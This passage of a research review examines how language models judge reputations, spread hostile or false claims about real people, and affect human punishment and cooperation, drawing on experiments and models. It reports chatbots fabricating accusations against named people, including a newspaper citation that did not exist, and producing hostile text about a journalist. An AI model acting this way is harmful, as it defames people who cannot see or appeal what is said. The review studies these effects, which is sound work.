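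Human observers have such biases too, but their biases vary, so someone judged unfairly by one person can seek a fairer judgment from another. If everyone consults the same model, its biases affect the same people every time.

The circumstances of the request had a larger effect. The models were almost 40 percent less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad recipient when the description named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits. This may be good judgement, since refusing to feed a hungry person is worse than declining a vague favour, even if that person has cheated before. But it also means users can influence the verdict by how much they say about the stakes.

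Pires and colleagues tested whether extra instructions could improve the rules four models used to judge reputations. One instruction told the model that its opinion could influence whether people help each other, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models moved towards image scoring, some only slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation fell from 70 to 44 percent. In the simulations, image scoring was the safest rule for private reputations but only the third best of four for public ones, so an instruction to maximise cooperation could end up reducing it.

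Another instruction told the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as it did. Llama 3.1 8B then approved of almost no one, and its approval rate for people who helped a good recipient fell from 85 to 2 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgments hardly changed under any of the instructions. Developers would therefore have to test each instruction on each model, because an instruction's wording is a poor guide to its effect.

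### AI as a carrier of gossip

A chatbot can also judge people whose conduct the user has not described. In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that some of what chatbots produce about people counts as gossip. They define gossip as something a speaker tells a listener about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and typically suggests that the person has broken some norm. They do not think that chatbots are conscious or have people's motives for gossiping.

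The main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who in 2023 published an unsettling conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft then restricted Sydney. Over the following months, readers sent Roose hostile answers that other companies' chatbots had given when asked about him. Google's Gemini criticised his "focus on sensationalism", and Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs about his failings, ending with "I hate Kevin Roose".

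Researchers thought online discussion of Sydney had probably entered the training data of later models. Krueger and Osler go further and treat the case as gossip that spread from one chatbot to another. They call such gossip "feral" because a person who tells an implausible story risks losing the listener's trust, while nothing similar restrains exchanges between chatbots. The case is weak evidence for this kind of spread, since models trained on the same human discussion could each have produced a hostile answer independently. AI agents also seem to gossip less readily than people. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) found gossip 2.6 to 6 times rarer on a forum for agents than on a human one.

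Either explanation is a problem for someone who checks a rumour by asking a second chatbot. Two models with overlapping training data can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who each saw what happened. People may also repeat a model's opinion as their own. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a language model had written a justification for a choice. They were right more often than chance, but less than 75 percent of the time. If three friends condemn someone after asking the same model, a listener may therefore mistake its opinion for three independent ones.

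Chatbots have already falsely accused real people. Krueger and Osler describe how ChatGPT falsely reported that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery and falsely linked an American radio host to embezzlement. ChatGPT also reported that the law professor Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexual harassment, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. These cases show that such errors occur and can be serious, but not how often they occur or how many people believed them.

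Users could also plant such stories deliberately. *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, a University of Exeter press release about the paper, reports that the philosophers predict people will feed gossip to chatbots, expecting the chatbots to spread it. Someone who slanders a rival in person risks being known as a slanderer, but a listener who gets the story from a chatbot may never learn who started it.

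### Correction and appeal

The strongest argument for an AI judge is that it could be more consistent than people. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts varied little with names and circumstances, but largely because it ignored most of the context, including whether a refusal was justified. Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the models most sensitive to names and wording, yet their rules sustained more cooperation when reputations were public.

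The simulations also assume that everyone adopts the model's verdict, but it is uncertain how much people would rely on it. Pires and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced users' judgements even though the advice was inconsistent, but they note that few studies have tested whether it would also influence judgements about who cooperated. People who know those involved may give the model's opinion little weight, whereas an employer reading a stranger's application has less other information to go on.

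Chatbots also increasingly adapt to their users. Krueger and Osler point out that chatbots remember earlier conversations and can answer the same question differently for different people. An assistant that has heard only Ann's complaints about Carl may side with her, while Ben's assistant sides with Ben, who thinks well of Carl. Such assistants would bring back private reputations and make each user more confident of being right.

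When there is a single record, a correction reaches everyone at once. If the judge has misrecorded Carl's conduct and he gets the entry changed, Ann and Ben both learn that he is honest, whereas a victim of ordinary gossip has to persuade people one at a time. But to appeal, Carl must know what the record says and have someone to complain to. Roose found out what chatbots were producing about him only because other people sent him screenshots. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and then rejects them, the applicant may never learn why. And if the accusation comes from a model's training data, there is no single entry to correct.

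The group model of Wei and colleagues suggests that giving people a way to regain a good reputation helps the whole community as well as the person accused. Under 12 of their 128 successful combinations, a population with too few people in good standing can become stuck with almost everyone regarded as bad. This happens when people with a bad reputation have little chance to improve it and observers wrongly condemn people far more often than they wrongly approve of them. In the case the researchers examined most closely, the danger disappeared when wrongful condemnations were no more than about 20 times as common as wrongful approvals. Some undeserved forgiveness can therefore help a community recover after trust has collapsed, even though it makes language models poor at stopping the first cheat.

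## Unfair treatment by AI and the willingness to punish people

AI systems help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a work shift or a government benefit. Someone who loses out unfairly may later see one person cheat another. Cian, Longoni and Kyung, writing for *The Conversation*, ask whether an employee who gets an unfair shift from an AI would be less willing to report a co-worker's misconduct. If so, AI could weaken third-party punishment even when it has nothing to do with the offence.

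### Two games

Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced indifference*, tested this idea in four experiments with 2,425 people. Each experiment had two games. In the first, an allocator divided money or time, and the participant had to accept the result. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI or human allocator. Both were unfair, giving participants much less than a third party got, as Longoni explains in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025).

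In the second game, participants could give up some of their own resources to punish a different human, who had been unfair to someone else.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair AI | Punished after unfair human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% | 7.0 points |
| 2a | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% | 9.9 points |
| 2b | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% | 10.2 points |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 13.4 points |

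Experiment 2a took place a year before ChatGPT's release and experiment 2b a year after, so familiarity with chatbots seems to make little difference. In experiment 3, the first game involved dividing time instead of money, and choices in the second game had real consequences. The gap was largest in this experiment, so the effect probably does not depend on choices being hypothetical or on the two situations being similar.

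In all four experiments, the odds of punishing were roughly half as high after unfair treatment by an AI as after unfair treatment by a human. In experiment 3, for example, 18 people punished for every 10 who didn't when the AI was unfair, compared with 34 for every 10 when a human was. The effect is small by the usual statistical standards. The correlation between the type of allocator and the decision to punish was between 0.10 and 0.15, so other things mattered much more to participants' decisions.

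Punishment was far more common in the experiments after experiment 1, probably because the second game changed. From experiment 2a onwards, the game included a fair player, and the punishing option appears to have rewarded that player. Participants who chose it may have wanted to help the fair player as much as to punish the unfair one. Only experiment 1 measured punishment by itself, and its evidence is the weakest of the four. If the type of allocator made no difference to punishment, a gap as large as the one in experiment 1 would still appear about 3 percent of the time.

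### Does less blame explain it?

In experiments 2a and 2b, people blamed an unfair AI less than an unfair human. According to Zhang and colleagues, blaming the AI less left people with less desire to see injustice punished, so they punished less in the second game. But the researchers randomly assigned only whether the allocator was an AI or a human, not how much people blamed it. Something else about dealing with an AI, such as feeling less involved with other people, could have reduced both blame and punishment.

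An experiment in *How Human is AI?* (2026) comes closer to varying blame itself. Participants first worked with ChatGPT, and some blamed it for poor performance while others encouraged it to feel proud. They then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had admitted to overlooking a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in the email. This fits the idea that blame carries over from a machine to a person, but praising ChatGPT may instead have softened the other group's emails. Writing an irritated email also takes less sacrifice than giving up money.

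People sometimes punish selfish machines about as often as selfish humans. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) let bystanders give up a quarter of their resources to halve those of a player who had refused to share. Bystanders punished 42 percent of selfish bots and 48 percent of selfish humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Punishing a bot also earned the punisher about as much trust from onlookers as punishing a human. Bystanders were more lenient when the victim was a bot, punishing only 27 percent of people who had refused to share with one.

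The bot had not harmed these bystanders, and they could act against the bot itself. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were victims who had to accept what the AI gave them, so the lower blame they reported may depend on the situation rather than reflect a general attitude to machines.

### The missing baseline

Everyone in the four experiments received an unfair allocation. Harrell and Traeger (2025) point out in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* that nobody dealt with a neutral or generous AI. Without that comparison, the results cannot show whether unfair AI makes people less willing to punish or unfair humans make them more willing.

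If people in experiment 1 would have punished 18.7 percent of the time after receiving a fair share, then unfair treatment by AI lowered the rate to 11.7 percent, and "indifference" is accurate. If they would have punished 11.7 percent of the time, then unfair treatment by AI had no effect, and unfair treatment by a human made people more punitive. The rate after fair treatment could also lie between these figures or outside them.

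Some evidence suggests that unfair treatment makes people more punitive. In *Neural mechanisms of the mood effects on third‐party responses to injustice* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 60 young adults in China acted as bystanders who could punish unfair strangers, both before and after playing a game. Half of them usually got the smaller share of 10 yuan in the game, and this half punished unfair strangers more afterwards. The shares appeared to depend on which card each person had picked, so no human allocator had wronged them.

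If this holds more widely, an unfair AI might also raise punishment, but by less than an unfair person does. The evidence is limited because every option in that game cost the bystander 3 yuan, so punishing cost no more than accepting the unfair split.

The answer affects what AI would do to a workplace. If an AI replaces a manager who allocated shifts unfairly and is just as unfair, the experiments suggest that staff will punish misconduct less than before, whatever the normal rate of punishment is. If an unfair AI replaces a fair manager, punishment will fall only if unfair treatment by AI pushes it below the normal rate. An AI that allocated shifts fairly might also reduce punishment, either because staff no longer had a grievance or because dealing with any AI has this effect.

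### Cooperation after dealing with a bot

Harrell and Traeger ran two preregistered experiments with 4,171 Americans to test whether the type of partner matters separately from how the partner behaves. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a bot or a human, and then ten rounds with a new human partner. The first partner was always a program, whichever description participants saw. It cooperated every time, refused every time, played tit-for-tat or chose at random.

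People who believed they had played with a bot cooperated less with the new human partner, regardless of how the bot had behaved. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of people who believed they had played with a human. In the second, their odds were about three quarters as high. If half of people cooperated after a supposed human partner, odds three quarters as high would mean that about 43 percent cooperated after a bot. Participants felt less empathy for bot partners, which explained part of the difference.

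The second experiment is the better test. In the first, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner wasn't real either, which could explain why they cooperated less. This difference in suspicion disappeared in the second experiment, when the researchers stopped pairing people who had been through the same condition.

These results suggest that even a fair AI might have reduced punishment in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But Harrell and Traeger had no group that went straight to the human partner, so playing with a supposed human may have made people more cooperative, rather than a bot making them less cooperative.

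The first partner's behaviour also affected how much people cooperated with the next one, by about the same amount whether the first was a bot or a supposed human. People cooperated more after a tit-for-tat partner and, as the rounds went on, less after one who always refused to cooperate. They do not seem to have discounted bad behaviour when it came from a machine.

### Harsher judgements and mixed results

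*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) found another kind of spillover. In two preregistered studies with 1,261 people, participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half of the participants thought it was a person called Alex. All participants then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, which read "Im bearly full!" Those who had knowingly worked with an AI rated it lower, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, even when they believed the writer would never see the rating.

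Harsher ratings and less punishment could both result from caring less about other people, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Punishing a cheat requires a sacrifice on someone else's behalf, and giving a low rating doesn't. But a low rating for a weak joke doesn't show how willing someone is to enforce a norm, and this study also had no group that worked alone.

*Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 158 people solved a language task with a human or a chatbot. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes to others and how much money they gave away. Working with the chatbot reduced prosociality only among participants who identified as women, apparently because they trusted the chatbot's benevolence less. An effect in one subgroup of such a small sample could easily be due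 to chance. Harrell and Traeger had 26 times as many participants and found that the effect of a bot partner did not differ between men and women.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no spillover. They put 236 people into groups of three, each with a fourth player that was always a program but was labelled as either human or AI. Over ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to contribute to a shared fund, and saw only the group's total. The label changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens. Participants then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group, and the label made no reliable difference there either.

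This is only weak evidence against the indifference effect. The design had no punishment, and two of each participant's three partners were human. Participants could not tell what the AI had contributed, so they could not blame it for giving nothing. The prisoner's dilemma also had only about 118 people under each label, too few to reliably detect a difference of 7 to 13 points, the range that Zhang and colleagues found.

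The only published repeat of the indifference experiment seems to be the team's own experiment 2b. An independent team would need to repeat the indifference experiment, preferably with one group that receives a fair allocation from an AI and another that receives one from a human.

### How long the effect might last

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues made only one later decision, so the results do not show whether the effect would last until the next day. Tey and colleagues also tested people immediately, and suggest that a break before judging someone's work might help. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative first partner had disappeared by the fifth round with the new partner. The harm from an uncooperative first partner appeared in the fourth round and lasted until the end of the game.

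In a 2026 commentary, *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues propose that repeated use could turn such short-term effects into habits. They call this "norm leakage". People who get used to giving curt orders to a chatbot that never objects may start to treat other people the same way, especially if the chatbot also flatters them. The commentary draws on the experiments by Zhang, Harrell and Tey and their colleagues.

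Gu and colleagues also cite *AI-induced dehumanization*, in which Kim and McGill found that people attribute a more humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional skills. They then see actual people as more like those machines, and therefore as less human. According to Gu and colleagues, this makes mistreatment of people more acceptable, which could discourage bystanders from acting even if no AI had treated them unfairly.

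There is little evidence over longer periods. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which heavier chatbot users socialised less with other people, but it had no group without AI, and lonelier people may have used chatbots more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study in which people talked to an assigned AI every other day for three weeks, but the study tracked how they felt about their relationships, not whether they would punish a stranger. Some users may practise patience with a chatbot, or keep their habits with machines separate from how they treat people.

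### What it would do to a norm

A modest fall in punishment can make cheating worthwhile when deterrence is only just strong enough. Suppose that cheating brings 10 points and a bystander who punishes takes 14 points from the cheat. If 77 percent of bystanders punish, as they did in experiment 3 after unfair treatment by a human, a cheat loses 10.8 points on average and would do better to be honest. If 64 percent punish, as they did after unfair treatment by an AI, the average loss is 9 points, which is less than the gain from cheating.

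Not every bystander will have just been treated unfairly by an AI. If the normal punishment rate is 77 percent, cheating becomes profitable only when about 44 percent of bystanders have been treated this way. If the normal rate is 64 percent, cheating is already profitable unless enough bystanders have recently been treated unfairly by a person.

More bystanders can also make up for a lower rate of punishment. At the rates from experiment 1, the chance that at least one of five bystanders punishes is 65 percent after unfair treatment by humans and 46 percent after unfair treatment by AI. With twenty bystanders, the chances are 98 and 92 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in a real crowd each person may leave it to the others.

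### Holding the organisation responsible

If lower blame causes the effect, the effect should shrink when people can blame someone for the AI's decision, such as the organisation that chose the system and can correct it. Researchers could test this by telling some participants which company deployed the unfair allocator and that its managers approved the rule. If those participants punished as often as people treated unfairly by a human, that would support the blame explanation and give organisations a way to prevent the effect.

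People sometimes hold a human responsible when an AI has played a part, as Leib and colleagues found for selfish people who had followed an AI's advice. But they could blame the machine instead of the organisation. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. A more humanlike allocator might therefore preserve people's sense of injustice but direct it at the AI, which has nothing to lose from being punished.

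Cian and colleagues recommend that companies disclose where their AI might make unfair decisions, and Longoni adds that people should be able to appeal. Disclosure alone could make unfairness seem like a normal fault of the technology. An appeal gives people a chance to reverse the decision, and it also gives them someone to hold responsible, because the organisation has to answer for the decision.

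## AI trading partners and the loss of refusals to deal

People can punish a cheat without fines or courts by buying from or hiring someone else, or by no longer returning the cheat's calls. Merchants enforce many contracts this way, by refusing to trade with anyone known for breaking them. If AI agents take over much of the buying, hiring and lending, a cheat's next partner may be a machine that deals with anyone who offers a good price. One such deal does little harm, but many of them reduce what a cheat stands to lose.

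### How many refusals a norm can lose

Suppose that someone gains 2 by cheating a partner but loses 5 if the next potential partner, who has heard about it, refuses to deal. If 60 percent of people refuse to deal with cheats, the expected loss is 3, which is more than the gain, so honesty is the better choice. The table shows what happens when some of the potential partners are AIs that deal with anyone.

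| Share of partners that are AIs | Chance of a refusal | Expected loss | Net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3 | −1 |
| A quarter | 45% | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| A third | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 30% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Cheating is more profitable than honesty once AIs that never refuse to deal with cheaters make up more than a third of partners, even though people refuse as often as before. AIs could prevent this even if they refused less often than people do. Honesty is more profitable as long as more than 40 percent of all partners refuse, so if half of the partners are AIs, slightly more than one in five of those AIs would have to refuse.

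This calculation assumes that cheats meet partners at random. If cheats can tell which partners are AIs, they can go straight to them, and a much smaller share of AI partners would remove the deterrent. People may also become less willing to refuse, because a trader who turns a cheat away loses a sale that an AI competitor then makes. But an AI could also check records that a busy person would not, and so refuse cheats more often than people do. The argument therefore applies only to AI agents that ignore how a partner has treated others.

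No experiment seems to have directly tested this argument by measuring whether people cheat more when AIs keep dealing with them. The evidence covers only parts of the argument, such as how people choose between human and AI partners and whether AI agents can refuse to deal with cheats.

### Choosing between people and generous AIs

Refusing to deal often means choosing someone else. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people choose when some of the candidates are unusually generous AIs. In two experiments with 675 participants, a selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. Invested points tripled to 30, and the candidate had already decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the reply. The same three players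 never met twice, so nobody could build a personal reputation.

In the first experiment, some groups contained only people. In others, half of the candidates were bots based on GPT-4o, but the selectors did not know this. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. The selectors did not learn to recognise the better partners, although the bots' messages were about two and a half times as long as people's, which could in principle have helped to identify them. When the selectors invested, they chose people 53 percent of the time, which is no different from chance. They missed the most profitable option in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent in the all-human groups.

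The selectors attributed the bots' generosity to people. In the first round they expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, close to the actual 12.9. By the ninth round they expected 13.7, but people returned only 9.7, slightly less than the 10 a selector could have kept. Hidden generous AIs can therefore protect untrustworthy people from refusals, because partners who would otherwise have become wary keep trusting them.

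The second experiment labelled the bots in some groups. In those groups, selectors chose people 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds but only 42 percent in the last five. The points they lost through poor choices fell from 3.9 to 2.7 a round. However, the labels mainly corrected selectors' low expectations of bots, and selectors still expected too much of people.

There was no clear evidence that losing business to bots made human candidates more generous. They returned an average of 12.2 points in the labelled groups and 11.0 in the unlabelled groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten rounds may be too few for such competition to have an effect, and the bots did not learn or adapt.

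### Reputations earned by dealing with bots

A norm also weakens if people stop caring how others treat the AIs. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025), Harrell and Traeger placed 2,192 people in networks of two people and two bots. After seeing how much a neighbour had given to someone else, each player could give that neighbour up to 10 tokens, which doubled in value for the recipient. The bots matched the amount the neighbour had given. People in half of the networks knew about the bots, and the rest believed that all four players were human.

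People gave about half a token less when they knew that bots were present. The drop came from people whose neighbour was a bot, and Harrell and Traeger attribute it to a belief that bots were less deserving of help. These people cared just as much about their own reputations. Because everyone responded to what others had given, the drop spread to the rest of the network.

A second experiment, with 1,985 people, separated the reasons for giving. Reputation still worked with bots present, as people were much more likely to give when an observer could reward them for it. They received a smaller reward, though, for helping a bot. The table shows how often participants gave a token to another person, depending on what that person had done before.

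| The other person's earlier choice | Recipient was human | Recipient was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 68% | 63% |
| Did not help | 16% | 22% |

Helping a human raised someone's chance of getting a token by 52 percentage points, and helping a bot raised it by 41, so the incentive to treat partners well was about a fifth weaker when the partner was a bot. Someone who cheats an AI may meet less disapproval from human onlookers, and the AI may also not refuse to deal with the cheater.

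### Helping everyone or shunning cheats

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare a Samaritan AI, which helps everyone, with a discriminatory AI, which helps only people who cooperate. The people in the model play a one-off prisoner's dilemma with humans and AIs, and they tend to copy those who earn more.

At the usual cost of 1 and benefit of 3, a Samaritan AI gives 3 to cooperators and defectors alike, so defectors always end up 1 ahead. A discriminatory AI gives 3 only to cooperators. If a share α of all partners are discriminatory AIs, a cooperator earns 3α − 1 more than a defector, so cooperation is profitable when α is above a third. In general, α must exceed c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit. The same threshold applies to how often people must meet again or know one another's reputations.

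Samaritan AIs can still raise cooperation because people may imitate them. In the model, a person compares their own earnings with another player's and copies that player with a probability that depends on the difference. The intensity of selection determines how strongly the difference affects that probability. A defector copies a cooperator who earns 1 less about 47 percent of the time when the intensity is low (0.1), but less than 1 percent of the time when it is high (5). Samaritan AIs never stop cooperating, so if people pay little attention to earnings, defectors always have cooperators to copy and gradually start cooperating themselves. Discriminatory AIs don't set this example because they defect against defectors.

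Booker and colleagues conclude that Samaritan AIs do more for cooperation in slow-moving societies, where people are cautious about changing their behaviour, and discriminatory AIs do more in fast-moving ones. However, their model doesn't test the argument about refusals, because its people either always cooperate or never do. Nobody refuses cheats, so Samaritan AIs have no human refusals to replace. When Pires and Santos modelled people who could refuse, agents that helped everyone made little difference to cooperation or reduced it.

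People also seem unlikely to imitate a generous AI. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the human candidates saw how much their rivals returned, but playing alongside generous bots did not make them more generous. Harrell and Traeger had their bots match what others gave because earlier research had found that agents that do this promote generosity, while agents that are generous or selfish towards everyone undermine it.

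Withholding can also help for reasons other than punishment. In the experiment in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, people tried to return to each neighbour what that neighbour had given them. They had only 30 units to share, so someone who had received 20 from each of two neighbours could not repay both in full. Bots that kept their resources made it easier for people to reciprocate.

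### Can language-model agents keep cheats out?

The discriminatory AI in the model by Booker and colleagues always knows whether its partner will cooperate. Real agents would have to infer this from their partners' reputations and be willing to act on it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, were among the first to test whether language models could do this with one another. Twelve copies of a model played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

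Donations grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and shrank with GPT-4o. One strategy from a late Claude generation began by giving 62 percent of its resources and gave much less to anyone who had just given under 24 percent. Donations failed to grow in two of the five Claude runs. The first generation in those two runs gave an average of 44 and 47 percent, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the successful runs, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome.

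Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Groups of Claude agents did this in fewer than one in a thousand encounters and mostly became richer. Groups of Gemini agents did it in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer, which suggests that agents need judgement about when to punish as well as the power to do so.

These agents received accurate records automatically, whereas those in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had to rely on gossip. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own long-term earnings, and no pair met twice. After each encounter, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

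| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip makes helping worthwhile for a selfish agent only if the agent gives future earnings enough weight. Zhu and colleagues show that cooperation can be stable if agents weight the next round's earnings at least c/b times as much as the present round's. Cooperation may still fail to develop, because an agent does best to refuse when the agents around it always refuse.

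The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, listed first in the table, responded most clearly to these incentives. In the main test, the next round counted for 99 percent as much as the present one. When this was cut to 10 percent, cooperation fell from 100 percent to zero with DeepSeek's reasoning model and from 98 percent to 1 percent with o4-mini. GPT-4o Mini kept helping everyone, although this was no longer to its advantage. When agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when gossip was allowed.

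Agents also used gossip to exclude cheats. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. With most models, the group also did better than two cheats who praised each other and lied about everyone else, because agents compared the gossip with their own experience. When reporting a refusal, reasoning models usually criticised the agent that had refused, while chat models mostly described it neutrally.

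These results count against the assumption that AIs will deal with anyone, but they also suggest it could hold for agents that exist for a single purchase or can return under a new name. If such an agent refuses to deal with cheats only to protect its own reputation, it has less reason to refuse. The tests also involved only language models dealing with one another. They didn't cover how models judge the conduct of people, and models' rules for doing so differ widely.

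### When people take advantage of AI partners

An AI partner that never refuses may also tempt people to exploit it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States from an earlier study. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second, who could then choose 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same country and role had.

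| Decision to cooperate | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the trust game | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player, once trusted | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Americans trusted the AI about as much as they trusted people, but were less than half as likely to repay its trust as a person's. Their machine penalty therefore did not arise because they expected the AI to cheat them. In Japan, the 10-point gap between second players with human and AI partners could be due to chance, although the study may have missed a small penalty. People who had exploited an AI also felt more guilt about it in Japan than in the United States, averaging 2.5 and 0.7 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6.

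An AI can reduce the penalty by cooperating less readily. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with other people, and the rest played with GPT-4 agents that had a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The fair persona balanced its own interests against shared ones, with a slight preference for its own.

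Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with people, even when they knew that their partners were machines. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and nearly a full standard deviation less with the selfish agents. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, whereas the fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then did not, mainly to avoid a risky or unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents showed the conditional cooperation people expect of one another. That would fit the argument about refusals, since the agent that always cooperated was easy to exploit. But the researchers varied whole personas rather than promise-breaking alone, so another feature of the fair agents could explain the result.

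The penalty can also disappear when nobody can tell who did what. That may be why the AI label mattered so little in the public-goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, where players saw only the group's total. The program's strategy also made no reliable difference, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average. Members of large groups often see only such totals, which protects human free riders too, because people can't refuse to deal with a cheat they can't identify.

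Even when people can identify an AI that enforces a norm, they give it less credit than they would give a person. Makovi and colleagues found that bots gained less trust than people did by helping others or by punishing those who refused to share. Harrell and Traeger attribute such differences to uncertainty about how people ought to treat bots, and say the differences can shrink when participants learn that others agree on a norm. Mutzner and colleagues describe a later study by Makovi's team in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. Participants cooperated more when they could punish, but they cooperated as much as people do with human partners only when they could both punish and reward.

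### AI that acts for someone else

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI's earnings did not go to anyone the participants knew about. This is true of the bots in the studies by Jiang, Harrell and Wang and their colleagues, and of the AI member in the public-goods game. Karpus and colleagues were interested in machines that people meet as someone else's tool, such as another person's self-driving car, but told participants only that they were playing with an AI. The language models in the gossip and donation games also had no human owners.

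Even if money seemed wasted on these AIs, that cannot fully explain why people were less generous to them. Harrell and Traeger cite earlier work in which people were also less generous to bots whose earnings went to another participant. Players in the games that Dvorak and colleagues studied likewise cooperated less with ChatGPT, even though it was deciding for a real person who kept the money.

Owners could restore some of the missing refusals, though, by telling their agents to avoid cheats. They have a reason to do so if people know whom an agent works for and can hold its dealings against its owner. Without such instructions, an agent is likely to look after only its owner's interests. For example, a retailer's agent that chooses suppliers by price, quality and reliable delivery will avoid one that delivers late, since that would hurt the retailer, but it has no reason to avoid one that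 cheats its workers or doesn't pay its taxes. The refusals most at risk are those that human buyers sometimes make because they object to such conduct, even though the supplier has done them no harm.

One proposal is to build agents that join in this enforcement, but they would need a way to decide which accusations to act on. A court may have found that the supplier evaded tax, or there may be only rumours on social media. A local politician might urge the retailer to drop a supplier who had opposed the politician's re-election. An agent that refused to deal in all three cases would punish tax evasion, but it would also punish people for being unpopular or for their politics.

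## AI that organises, persuades or sanctions a group

An agent that refuses to deal with cheats needs a reliable way to learn who they are. Merchants in medieval Europe had the same problem when they traded with strangers from distant towns, because no state could enforce a debt against someone who had gone home. They developed their own commercial law, with fellow merchants as judges to settle disputes. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how such judges could have kept traders honest without any power to seize goods or jail anyone. The judge in the model is an intermediary that makes reputation work better, and an AI in a similar position could at most do the same.

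### The merchant judges

In the model, no two traders meet twice, and outsiders cannot see whether a trade was honest. Suppose that an honest trade earns each side 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 3 and the partner loses 2. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Without a judge, cheating is better whatever the partner does, so honest trade disappears. With a judge, each trade goes through six steps:

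1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee, here 0.25, to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade. If either has skipped the query or has an unpaid judgment, neither trades honestly, which amounts to refusing to deal.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can appeal to the judge, which takes time and trouble worth 1, but only after having paid for the query.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages, here 4.
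5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Nobody can force the payment.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment and reports it to future partners who ask.

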